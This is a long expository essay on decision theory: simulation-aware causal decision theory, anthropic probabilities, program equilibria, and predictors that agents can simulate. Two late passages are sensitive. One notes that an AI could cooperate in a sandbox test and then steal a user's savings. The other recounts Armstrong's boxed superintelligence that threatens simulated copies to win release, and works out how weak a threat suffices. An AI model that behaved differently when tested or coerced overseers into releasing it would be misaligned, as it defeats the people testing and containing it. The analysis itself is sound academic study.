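The eight cents are the difference between an average gain and an average loss. At this value of p, the real participant takes both boxes about once in 6,000 games, which earns her an average of 17 cents. The opaque box is empty only if at least two of the three simulations take both boxes. The probability of that is about 1 in 12 million, so an empty box costs her an average of about eight cents.

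The participants can reach the same policy while deliberating. Each of them thinks she has a 1/4 chance of being real. If she is simulated, her choice makes a difference only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). CDT's gain from one-boxing is therefore

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000.

This is zero at the same value of p, so she has no reason to regret either result of randomizing. Two-boxing would look better at a slightly higher p, and one-boxing would look better at a slightly lower one. Neal concludes that we should not treat the real and simulated participants as one person who must make a single choice, since the extra money comes from games in which they choose differently.

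If a participant is certain that all the others will take two boxes (p = 0), the same formula gives −$250. No single simulation can then change the majority, so CDT favors two boxes for her as well. All four take two boxes, and the real one gets $1,000. CDT therefore permits both the best policy in this game and a very poor one. This can't happen when the predictor runs only one simulation, because the simulated choice then always determines what is in the box.

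### How likely is it that you are simulated?

If the predictor will certainly run one simulation, there are two participants, and even odds of being the simulation seem natural. The odds are harder to determine when the predictor might not run one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give an example in which the predictor tosses a coin and is right 75% of the time. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the participant and fills the box if the simulation takes one box.

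This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she does not know which day it is. *Halfers* think her probability for heads should be 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake and has learned nothing new. *Thirders* think it should be 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

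The two views give different answers in the 75% case:

- Under halfing, the participant gives tails a probability of 1/2. If the coin landed tails, she is equally likely to be the real participant or the simulated one, so the chance that she is simulated is 1/4.
- Under thirding, there are three situations she could be in (real after heads, real after tails, and simulated after tails), and they occur equally often. The chance that she is simulated is 1/3.

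CDT's gain from one-boxing is then ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $1,000 = $249,250 for a halfer. For a thirder, it is ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $332,667.

Before the coin lands (*ex ante*), a policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing is worth $251,000, so one-boxing gains $499,000 per game. CDT's gains are per choice, so to compare them we multiply by 1.5, the average number of choices in a game (one after heads and two after tails). The thirder's gain becomes exactly $499,000, but the halfer's becomes only $373,875.

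In 100 games with 50 heads and 50 tails, there are 100 real choices and 50 simulated ones. If everyone takes one box instead of two, the simulated choices gain $50 million and the real ones lose $100,000, a net gain of $499,000 per game. A thirder weights each situation by its share of these 150 choices, while a halfer gives the simulated choices too little weight.

Both kinds of participant take one box here, but with other amounts they can disagree. If the opaque box could hold only $2,500, one-boxing would still be the better policy ex ante, with an expected payoff of $1,875 against $1,625 for two-boxing. The thirder would take one box because she expects to gain about $167 by doing so, but the halfer would take both because she expects one-boxing to leave her $125 worse off.

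The probability of being simulated also depends on why the predictor is sometimes wrong. Suppose it always runs the simulation, but an assistant fills the box wrongly in 25% of games. The predictor is still right 75% of the time, but every game now contains one real and one simulated choice, so halfers and thirders agree that the agent has a 50% chance of being simulated.

| | Coin, halfing | Coin, thirding | Careless assistant |
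|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being simulated | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| CDT's gain per choice | $249,250 | $332,667 | $249,500 |
| Average choices per game | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Gain per choice × choices per game | $373,875 | $499,000 | $499,000 |

A similar agreement arises in counterfactual mugging, which *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* also discusses. A predictor tosses a coin, and on tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it gives her $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. If the predictor simulates her on heads to see whether she would pay, then an agent who is asked for the money may be that simulation, even though she seems to know that the coin landed tails and that paying is a pure loss. There is one such request whichever way the coin lands, so halfers and thirders both give her even odds of being the simulation. CDT therefore recommends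 paying, which has an expected value $499,950 higher than refusing.

### Which view is right?

Neal argues for thirding with a bet offered to Beauty each time she wakes, which wins $2 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads. In 100 experiments with 50 heads, accepting every time wins $200 on tails and loses $150 on heads. A halfer who looks at each bet separately expects to lose 50 cents and refuses, while a thirder expects to win about 33 cents and accepts. Neal considers the arguments for thirding conclusive. But a halfer could also accept the bet if she reasoned, as EDT allows, that accepting now means she also accepts on any other awakening. The example therefore shows that thirding leads to good bets when combined with CDT, but it is less clear whether it shows what Beauty should believe.

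Thirding also has the awkward consequence that a thirder should greatly prefer theories with more observers in her position, even against strong evidence. Neal discusses this for theories about the universe. Suppose a participant thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the predictor runs a million simulations of her, and that otherwise it runs none. The expected number of simulations is 1,000, against one real participant, so a thirder would be 99.9% sure that she was simulated. A halfer would put the probability at about 0.1%.

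Neal's own method is to treat everything you remember as evidence, but only as evidence that someone with those memories exists. This usually agrees with thirding. When the coin lands tails, two participants deliberate, and if their experiences differ even slightly, the chance that one of them has exactly your experiences is about twice what it is on heads. But if the simulation is perfect, someone with your memories exists whichever way the coin lands, so your memories are no evidence about the coin. The probability that you are simulated would apparently be 1/3 for a slightly inaccurate simulation and 1/4 for a perfect one, and it is hard to see why such a small difference in accuracy should matter so much.

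### Can CDT always reach the best policy?

Cooper and colleagues ask whether the right beliefs about being simulated would always let a CDT agent follow the best ex ante policy. They use a general form of thirding, in which the probability of being in a situation s is

P(s) = (expected number of times s occurs) / (expected number of choices in total).

They also need to allow for cases like Neal's three simulations, where the effect of a choice depends on what the other instances do. A policy is *ratifiable* if, according to CDT, an agent who expects to follow it cannot do better by acting differently on one occasion.

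Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved part of the answer in 1997. They showed that if the agent's policy affects things only through exact copies of the agent, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under CDT with thirding. Jessica Taylor stated a closely related theorem in 2016, that in "memoryless Cartesian environments" CDT with the self-indication assumption (another name for this form of thirding) permits every policy that updateless decision theory recommends.

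Oesterheld and Conitzer later showed that the ratifiable policies in Piccione and Rubinstein's setting are exactly those where shifting a little probability toward any act would not raise the ex ante value. In Neal's example with three simulations, for instance, multiplying CDT's gain per choice by the four choices in each game gives 6,000,000p(1 − p) − 1,000 dollars, the rate at which the expected payoff rises with p.

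Cooper and colleagues extend these results to predictors and other agents that are not copies. They describe each one by a *dependence function* F, which gives its policy for every policy the agent might have. For a choice between two acts, F(p) might be the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent takes one box with probability p. Their main results depend on how well-behaved F is:

1. Sometimes F behaves exactly as if the predictor ran a fixed number of independent simulations and applied a rule to the results. This is possible when F can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients, such as 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p). The agent can then reason as though those simulations existed, and every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable.
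2. If F is only continuous, the agent can approximate it with more and more simulations. The best policies for the approximations get closer and closer to the best policies for the real problem.
3. If F is differentiable, the agent can use imaginary simulations that are accurate only for small changes to the policy she expects to follow. She can also do without simulations and weight each predictor according to how its behavior responds to hers. In both cases, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable.

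One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora has to choose twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoff is 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

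We would get this probability if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Under thirding, she gives herself a 1/7 chance of being the real one.

Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is ratifiable and has an expected payoff of about 2.19. Always defecting, which gives her 2.08, is also ratifiable, and so is her worst policy, cooperating with probability 0.36, which gives her about 1.68. The theorems therefore show that CDT permits the best policy, but they don't show that a CDT agent will find it.

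Cooper and colleagues prove that if F may be discontinuous, no reasonable theory of beliefs about simulation makes the ex ante optimal policy ratifiable in every problem. A reasonable theory, in their sense, requires an agent to give some probability to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, to believe that her act influences what that copy does, and to give no probability to situations that cannot occur. Nozick's problem is discontinuous because he stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees that the participant will randomize. The box is therefore full at p = 1 and empty at p = 0.9999, so the theorems that require continuity do not apply.

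### Does the simulation have to be conscious?

Neal assumes that a detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. A participant might instead think it would be a "zombie", which behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing. Since she knows she is conscious, she could then conclude that she is real. Neal thinks she should then treat the simulation like a prediction based on group statistics, and take both boxes.

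This reasoning would cost her a lot of money. The zombie goes through the same steps, announces that it is conscious and therefore real, and takes both boxes, so the real participant finds the opaque box empty. A follower of CDT could reply that she was right about being real and got $1,000 more than she would have by taking only the opaque box. But she would have done better to adopt a different rule before the scan.

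We may not need to settle whether the simulation is conscious. If the agent is a program, we can ask whether its reasoning should allow for the possibility that the predictor is running it. That question makes sense even if no run of the program involves any experience. The answer depends on whether the simulation has the same evidence as the original and draws the same conclusions from it.

A predictor has a reason to make the simulated room indistinguishable from the real one, because a difference could make its prediction wrong. If the simulated room had a sign reading "this is a simulation", the simulated participant could take one box, and the real one, seeing no sign, could safely take both.

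The question is harder when the simulation is coarse. The predictor might leave out thoughts about being simulated because they rarely affect what people do. A participant who knows this and has such thoughts can infer that she is real. But if the thoughts change her choice, the predictor has left out something that affects her behavior. Her suspicion that she is simulated therefore makes most sense if the simulation is detailed enough to include that suspicion.

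Cooper and colleagues suggest a much broader standard. If an agent is sure that something will act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself, even if it is only a prediction in the predictor's mind. This resembles Oesterheld's behaviorist criterion and has the same difficulty with the look-up predictor. They also don't require the agent and her possible counterparts to observe the same things. Without that choice, twins wearing different-colored shoes could each tell which one they were, and under CDT they would again defect. But if a twin can look down and see her own shoes, it is odd to call her uncertain about who she is.

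### Does the simulation have to care about the original?

The predictor will presumably shut down a simulated participant soon after she chooses. If she cares only about what happens to her, the money in the real box is no use to her. One-boxing then gains her nothing if she is simulated and costs her $1,000 if she is real. If she thinks the two are equally likely, CDT favors two-boxing by $500.

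A commenter pointed out to Aaronson that someone running a simulated world could wait for the choice before deciding what was in the simulated boxes. Aaronson replied that the simulated participant's goal is still, by assumption, to maximize what the real participant earns. Neal noted in 2006 that this assumption is easy to satisfy if the participant planned all along to give the money to charity. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the assumption may be a weak point, but adds that anyone designing an agent would want its simulations to care about what the original earns.

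In his later paper, Neal goes further and doubts that a simulation could coherently lack concern for the original participant. He argues that such a simulation would care about "me" but not about someone almost exactly like her. Since who she is changes from minute to minute, the same attitude should make her indifferent to her own future self. This seems too strong. Someone can care about her future self because that person will develop from her, and the original participant does not develop from the simulation. Both develop from the person who walked into the scanner. This may give that person a reason to want each to care about the other, but it doesn't make indifference incoherent.

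The participant wouldn't need to care very much about the original. Suppose that, if she is simulated, a dollar for the original is worth w times as much to her as a dollar for herself would be if she were real. If she is equally likely to be real or simulated, one-boxing is better when w is above 0.001. Most people would probably care at least that much about someone with their own memories and family. The argument is therefore fairly safe for ordinary people and these amounts of money, but it can't be a general defense of CDT, which is supposed to apply to selfish agents as well.

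### Does the predictor have to simulate?

A participant may not know how the predictor works. Suppose she thinks it simulates her once with probability c, and otherwise uses a method that does not run her. On average, a game then contains one real choice and c simulated ones, so a thirder puts the probability that she is the simulation at c/(1 + c). This is above 1/1001 when c is above 0.001.

An FDT agent starts to take one box at the same threshold when a predictor sometimes consults a faithful model and sometimes uses a demographic rule. In both calculations, one-boxing gains c × $1,000,000 per game and costs $1,000. (A halfer needs c to be about twice as high.) So if every faithful model is a simulation the agent might be in, CDT with thirding and FDT lead to the same choice in this problem.

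FDT and CDT differ when a prediction depends on the agent's function but doesn't involve running the agent. If the predictor proves in two lines that the Collatz agent takes one box on 2¹⁰⁰⁰, it runs no simulation that the agent could be. FDT still recommends taking one box, but CDT recommends taking both unless the agent accepts something like Cooper and colleagues' broader standard.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that uncertainty about being simulated cannot rescue CDT. He thinks one-boxing may be right even if the predictor uses the agent's genes or observes many similar people instead of running a simulation, though Neal and the defenders of FDT would disagree about those cases. He also points out that this uncertainty does not rescue CDT for selfish agents. His main example combines the two objections.

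In this example, an AI running in a deterministic simulation cares only about getting money for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, send the copy far away and give both exactly the same inputs. Each can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. Both are certain to make the same choice, so each will end up with either $1,000,000 or $1,000. Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to take the $1,000.

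CDT nevertheless recommends taking it. The AI may not know which of the two it is, but in either case sending the money causes it to lose $1,000 and benefits only the other. Carlsmith adds that cooperation could still be right if each AI knew which it was, say because one had a blue hat and the other a red one, as long as their choices remained strongly correlated.

Carlsmith also doubts that the possibility of being simulated explains why one-boxing is attractive. He imagines playing Newcomb's problem many times with toy money and finding the opaque box full whenever he takes it alone. By the time he played for real money, he would expect one-boxing to make him rich without wondering whether he was simulated. This is weaker evidence against using the possibility of simulation to justify one-boxing, since an argument can justify a choice without being what first made it appealing. He also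 notes that the intuition is strongest when the predictor can anticipate any whim, which seems to require a very detailed model of him.

Cooper and colleagues' method can produce cooperation in the example with the two AIs, A and B. A would have to give some probability to being B, while still caring only about the money that goes to A, and B would have to do the same with the roles swapped. But neither AI is simulating the other, and in the version with hats, each can see which one it is.

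The probabilities in their method are also partly arbitrary. Dorothea could just as well suppose that Theodora runs four simulations each time and ignores one. Her chance of being real would fall from 1/7 to 1/9, but the same policies would be ratifiable. Nothing about Theodora determines which number is right, because she may not be running any simulations. It is therefore hard to regard these numbers as Dorothea's beliefs about whether she is real or simulated. They work better as a way of calculating how much depends on her policy. An FDT agent tries to estimate the same thing without supposing that it might be in a simulation.

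## What happens when the agent also models its predictor?

So far, the agent has at most wondered how its predictor works. If it has the predictor's source code, it could run the predictor to find out. But suppose Newcomb's predictor works by running the agent, and the agent begins by running the predictor. The predictor then runs the agent running the predictor, and so on, and neither ever reaches an answer.

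If an agent and its predictor simulate each other, as two programs might in a prisoner's dilemma, the chain of simulations ends only if some program in the chain acts without simulating the other in full. It might do this because of a random draw, or because it lacks the computing power to go on.

### A small chance of acting at once

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program for the prisoner's dilemma, now known as the ε-grounded FairBot, that works like this:

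1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy what it does.

When two of these programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations that ends when a program in it cooperates immediately. Every program earlier in the chain copies that choice, so both players always cooperate. If ε is 0.01, a chain contains 99 simulations on average, but about one in a thousand contains more than 680.

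We can use the payoffs from Critch's prisoner's dilemma to see why nobody gains by submitting a less cooperative program. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability p whenever it runs against the grounded program. The grounded program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent's expected payoff is

1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

This payoff rises with p as long as ε is below 1/2, so the opponent should always cooperate. If ε is 0.01, it gets 2 by always cooperating and only 1.02 by always defecting. But this assumes the opponent can't tell when it is being simulated. If it could, it would cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and get 3.

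Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Like tit for tat, his program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, although it could get more by defecting. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, covers ways to avoid this.

A grounded program predicts its opponent by running the opponent's code, but this run doesn't reproduce the real opponent's trace. The simulated opponent makes its own random draws, so it might start a chain of 200 simulations when the real opponent starts a chain of 40. The prediction is still right because both chains end in cooperation.

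The method fails with three players. Suppose each program acts at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. When ε is 0.01, each simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average, and there is only about a 1% chance that the process ever ends. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call this a "hydra" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but if it saw player 2 defect, it couldn't determine whether player 2 had defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3.

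A solution published in conference proceedings in 2025 gives every program the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts at once. Otherwise, it runs all the programs on shortened versions of the sequence and responds to what they did.

For example, suppose ε is 0.01 and the sequence begins 0.4, 0.7, 0.002. The count is two. The program first runs all the programs on the sequence that starts at 0.002, where they all act at once. It then runs them all on the sequence that starts at 0.7, where they have access to one earlier round. The count limits the depth of the simulations, so the process always ends, and no program can detect whether it is running inside a longer sequence.

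With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on them. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that work by simulation cannot always do this.

### When the agent can run its predictor

The chain also ends if one side has too little computing power to run the other. In 2010, Gary Drescher used this to pose the problem "agent simulates predictor", which he distilled from cases that Wei Dai and others had discussed.

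In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can reason about the agent's behavior in general terms. Because the agent can run the predictor, it finds out what the prediction is before choosing. It then treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes, since that gets it $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. The predictor can work this out without running the agent, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to run the predictor might have taken only the opaque box and received $1,000,000.

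*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts a game with a similar result that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. One player is a human, and the other is an agent that can simulate the human perfectly. A human who knows this can write 9. The agent foresees the 9 and does best by writing 1. Two ordinary players might have settled on 5 each.

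### A formal model

Slepnev also devised a formal model of agent simulates predictor, which Patrick LaVictoire later wrote out. The predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA is sound, but it can only consider proofs up to some length N. The agent uses the weaker axioms of PA, but it can search through proofs of any length because it has a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reveals whether an unbounded search would ever succeed. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* describes this as a contest between stronger axioms and stronger powers of deduction.

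The predictor fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000. If there is none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It performs the act in the first proof it finds. We can work out what happens as follows:

1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove its result by going through it step by step. The agent can therefore prove whether the box is full.
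2. Suppose the box is full. PA then proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. The agent can't first find a proof that taking one box leads to $1,001,000, because it would then take one box and get only $1,000,000, so PA would have proved something false. The agent takes both boxes.
3. Suppose the box is empty. For the same reason, the agent finds no proof that an act leads to $1,000,000 or more. It moves on to $1,000 and finds a proof for taking both boxes, so it takes both.
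4. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. This argument is short, and it relies on PA being sound, which ZFC can prove. If N is large enough, the predictor finds the argument and leaves the box empty.

LaVictoire also considers what happens if the two sides swap strengths.

| | Agent simulates predictor | Agent trusts predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor searches | ZFC proofs up to length N | PA proofs of any length |
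| Agent searches | PA proofs of any length | ZFC proofs up to length N |
| Agent can prove | Whether the box is full | That the box is full if and only if it takes one box |
| Agent gets | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the swapped version, the agent can't follow the predictor's search. But it knows that its own search will end, so PA can prove what it will do. It also knows that PA proves nothing false, and concludes that the prediction will match its action. The highest payoff it can then prove is $1,000,000 for taking one box, so it takes one box.

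The agents in both versions follow a form of updateless decision theory, which is supposed to recommend one-boxing. This form requires an agent to ignore what it observes, but not what it can deduce. That doesn't help the first agent, because it deduces the prediction rather than observing it.

### Possible solutions

LaVictoire's swap gets the agent a million dollars, but only by making it too weak to run the predictor. The swap also requires the agent to have stronger axioms than the predictor. The agent and predictor can't each have axioms that prove the other's consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem both sets would then be inconsistent.

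Vladimir Nesov suggested that a powerful agent could choose not to run the predictor. It would instead decide quickly, using only a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor could follow its reasoning. This seems sensible but is hard to turn into a general rule, because the agent has to realize early in its thinking that further thought would hurt it.

Another proposal is for the agent to look for a formula that gives its payoff for each act, and then choose the act with the highest payoff. But it might first find the formula "the payoff is $1,000 whatever I do". If it then took both boxes, the predictor could foresee this and leave the opaque box empty, and the formula would be correct. The agent's payoff would depend on the order in which it tested formulas.

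Abram Demski has defended an approach called *policy selection*. The agent thinks briefly and chooses a policy for how to use whatever it later discovers. It then thinks for as long as it needs and carries out the policy. In Drescher's problem, it could choose to take one box even if it later runs the predictor. The predictor only needs to predict the brief first stage.

It is hard to decide how long the first stage should last. If it is too long, the predictor can't follow it, but if it is too short, the agent might choose a bad policy, perhaps because it hasn't yet understood that it is facing a predictor. The agent must also be willing to act against its later knowledge. If the predictor fails to follow even the first stage and leaves the box empty, the agent will find this out and still take only the empty box. People who side with MacAskill about the bomb will probably think this is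 irrational, while Demski would judge the policy by the odds before the prediction.

### An accurate prediction without a copy

In Slepnev's model, the predictor is right about the agent even though no one has run the agent for it. The four-step argument relies only on the fact that the agent takes the act with the best payoff it can prove, and leaves out the steps of the agent's search and which proofs it tests. The only full simulation is the agent's simulation of the predictor, which doesn't contain a copy of the agent.

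An agent that has examined its predictor's whole computation and found only a search for proofs has no reason to wonder whether it is inside the predictor. Self-locating uncertainty therefore gives it no reason to one-box, and a CDT agent would take both boxes.

FDT's recommendation is less clear. If the agent's function had output "one box", the predictor's argument would have failed, so the prediction seems to depend on the decision. But the agent has also proved what the prediction is. When it supposes that its function has a different output, it has to decide whether to hold that theorem fixed. The same difficulty arose with the Collatz agent's acts on 28 and 29.

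The problem also shows that an agent's payoff can depend on its algorithm even when its input-output function stays the same. Suppose two agents both take one box, but one decides immediately and the other decides after a calculation too long and complicated for the predictor to follow. The predictor fills the box for the quick agent and leaves it empty for the slow one. Real predictors are likely to treat agents differently in this way, because any predictor with limited computing power will find some agents easier to understand than others. Arguably, though, this is no longer Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor would treat the two agents alike.

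### Paying to simulate another player

In Slepnev's number game, the agent does worse because it can simulate the human. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies when the ability to simulate another player makes the players better or worse off, using games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn exactly what the other will do.

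Their main example is about trust. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes the savings and the profit. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox first, and she then trusts it only if it cooperated there. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

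| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium, because Bobble would do better by defecting if she trusted it. With the last row, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice simulates the AI with probability 5/6 and trusts it blindly with probability 1/6, while Bobble tells the AI to defect 7% of the time. Bobble gets $25,000 on average whether the AI cooperates or defects, since 1/6 × $150,000 is $25,000. Alice gets $16,250 on average whether she simulates or trusts blindly.

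Alice has to simulate with probability 5/6 to keep Bobble indifferent at any cost between $0 and $20,000, so making simulation cheaper doesn't make her use it more. It does make Bobble defect less often, only 1% of the time if the simulation costs $1,000. The equilibrium in which Alice walks out still exists at all of these costs, so being able to simulate makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

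Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result about games in which the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other. More precisely, these are games in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the player who might be simulated could commit to an act in advance. Apart from some games with ties between payoffs, allowing simulation in these games creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, as long as simulating subtracts little enough from the simulator's payoff.

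In other games, simulation can hurt both players. Suppose two people could start a business that would earn each of them 100. One of them would protect her share with a password. If her partner could cheaply simulate her choosing the password, he would steal the money. She expects this and refuses to start the business, so both would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use.

Alice's table doesn't require the programmer to run the AI. If the programmer could prove, for the same $7,000, what the AI would do, the equilibria would be the same. If the programmer does run it, the AI must be unable to tell the sandbox from Alice's real account or to act on the difference. Otherwise, it could cooperate in the sandbox and then steal her savings.

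### Simulations within simulations

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the same three authors, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, later considered two AI agents facing a prisoner's dilemma. Before the agents act, a device shows them both a simulation in which copies of them play the same game.

A single simulation doesn't lead to cooperation. Agents who have watched one know that they are real, so they know their choices can't affect what the other agent does. Both therefore defect, whatever they saw.

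In the recursive version, the simulated agents also have the device, as do the agents in any simulation they watch. Each time someone uses the device, there is a small chance, such as 1%, that it doesn't run another simulation, in which case the agents at that level have to act immediately. Agents at every higher level see the results of all the simulations below them and then act, but only the real agents' choices determine the payoffs.

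Suppose both agents follow a "grim trigger" strategy, in which they cooperate unless they have seen someone defect in a simulation. An agent who has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real, regardless of how many simulations she has seen. We can use Critch's payoffs again to compare her options:

- If she cooperates, the real players both cooperate, and she gets 2.
- If she defects and is real, she gets 3. If she defects and is simulated, everyone above her sees it and defects, so the real payoff is 1. On average, she gets 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1, or 1.02.

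These amounts match what an opponent gets by cooperating or defecting against the grounded program when ε is 0.01. As in that case, cooperating is better when the chance of stopping is below 1/2.

The agents don't need EDT or FDT to cooperate here, because a simulated agent's act causes the agents above her to see it. But they have to care about the real payoff even if they are simulated, which Kovařík and colleagues assume. Thirders and most halfers also agree about the 1%, because by the time an agent chooses, she knows how many simulations are below her, and each game has only one level with that number.

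Kovařík and colleagues prove that the recursive game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which future rounds count for slightly less. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. Well-known theorems about repeated games therefore apply, including ones that allow unfair results. For example, one agent could threaten to defect forever unless the other accepts being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Kovařík and colleagues expect that players would agree to use the device only if they all thought they would gain from it.

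Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on the number of simulations having no known limit. If the device could run at most three, agents who saw three simulations would know that they were real and would defect. Agents who saw two would know that their own choices could not prevent that defection, so they would defect too, and the same reasoning applies to agents who saw one or none.

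Finally, the agents must be unable to tell which level they are on. Kovařík and colleagues think this is easy to arrange in simple cases. In their example, Alice and Bob each authorize a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each gives her a program that reads a list of results from the simulations below it and returns a number. Cecile runs the recursive simulation on her own computer and donates whatever the top-level programs return. As long as her computer is secure, neither program can find out whether Cecile will donate the amount it returns. Hiding the level would be much harder if the programs had to make the donations from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, because Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

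## Could someone influence an agent by simulating it?

Alice and Bob agree to let Cecile simulate their programs. But someone could also simulate an agent without its consent, and reward or punish the simulated agents for what they choose. This could influence the original agent in four steps:

1. A party runs many simulations of the agent facing a choice. From the inside, each seems exactly like the original's situation.
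2. The party rewards simulated agents that choose as it wishes, or punishes those that don't.
3. The original learns or works out that this is happening, and can't tell whether it is one of the simulated agents.
4. It therefore gives weight to the rewards and punishments, even though the party can't deliver them to the original.

*The Hour I First Believed* (2018) calls this *simulation capture*, a new name for an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. In Armstrong's thought experiment, you have trapped a superintelligent AI in a box, where it can only compute and talk to you. It tells you that it is simulating a million conscious copies of you and will torture them unless you let it out. You reply that you don't care about copies. The AI then says that it started the simulations five minutes ago and that every copy is hearing this same message, so you could be one of the copies it is threatening.

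### Nine simulations and one original

Suppose the AI runs only nine simulations of the listener. If she thinks she is equally likely to be any of the ten instances, including the real one, she should be 90% confident that she is simulated. Let L be how bad the torture would be for her, and let S be how bad it would be, on the same scale, to release the AI into the real world.

| | She is simulated | She is the original |
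|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cost of refusing | L | 0 |
| Cost of yielding | 0 | S |

She yields if 0.9 × L is greater than 0.1 × S, that is, whenever L is more than a ninth of S. With n simulations, L only has to be more than S/n, so a party with enough computing power can make her yield with a mild threat.

For this argument to work, the listener only has to care about what happens to herself. The argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem relied on a stronger assumption, that a simulated participant cares about what the original would earn.

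The AI might also be lying. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 10% chance that it has run nine simulations of her and a 90% chance that it has run none. A halfer would be 9% confident that she is one of the simulations, and a thirder about 47%, so thirders are much easier to threaten with an unproven claim.

### Should she count the instances equally?

The philosopher Adam Elga considered a similar threat earlier, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends misleading messages, informs him that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate is reading the same message, and the Force will torture the duplicate if he doesn't surrender within ten minutes. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be either man, and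 should surrender.

Elga's principle is that two predicaments deserve equal credence if they are subjectively indistinguishable and belong to the same possible world. He defends it with a story in which researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Suppose someone wakes up and learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga argues that he should still give heads a probability of 10%, since he has learned nothing about the coin.

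This is correct only if he was initially 50% confident of being Al. If he had been 90% confident, "heads and Al" and "tails and duplicate" would each have had a probability of 9%, and he would now give heads a probability of 50%. So anyone who rejects equal counting will also reject the claim that he has learned nothing about the coin, and Elga acknowledges that this claim is the controversial step.

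Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the principle, arguing that such principles usually confuse risk, where there are definite odds, with uncertainty, where there may be none. If he is right, the listener doesn't have to accept the 0.9 figure. This may not help her much, because when L equals S, any probability above 0.5 is enough to make her yield.

Even if Elga is right, his principle covers only instances in the same possible world. Armstrong's listener, unlike Dr. Evil, isn't certain that the message she receives is true, and she can't use the principle to work out how likely the AI is to be lying.

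*The Hour I First Believed* also suggests a stranger version of the threat, in which identical copies of a consciousness are really one consciousness running in several places. If the AI made a million copies of you and then altered them slightly, 99.9999% of you would be inside the simulation. One commenter on the post objected that, on this view, a perfect replica of you on the Moon would immediately make you half as conscious. This seems like a good objection to the stranger version, but the original threat requires only that you be unsure which instance you are.

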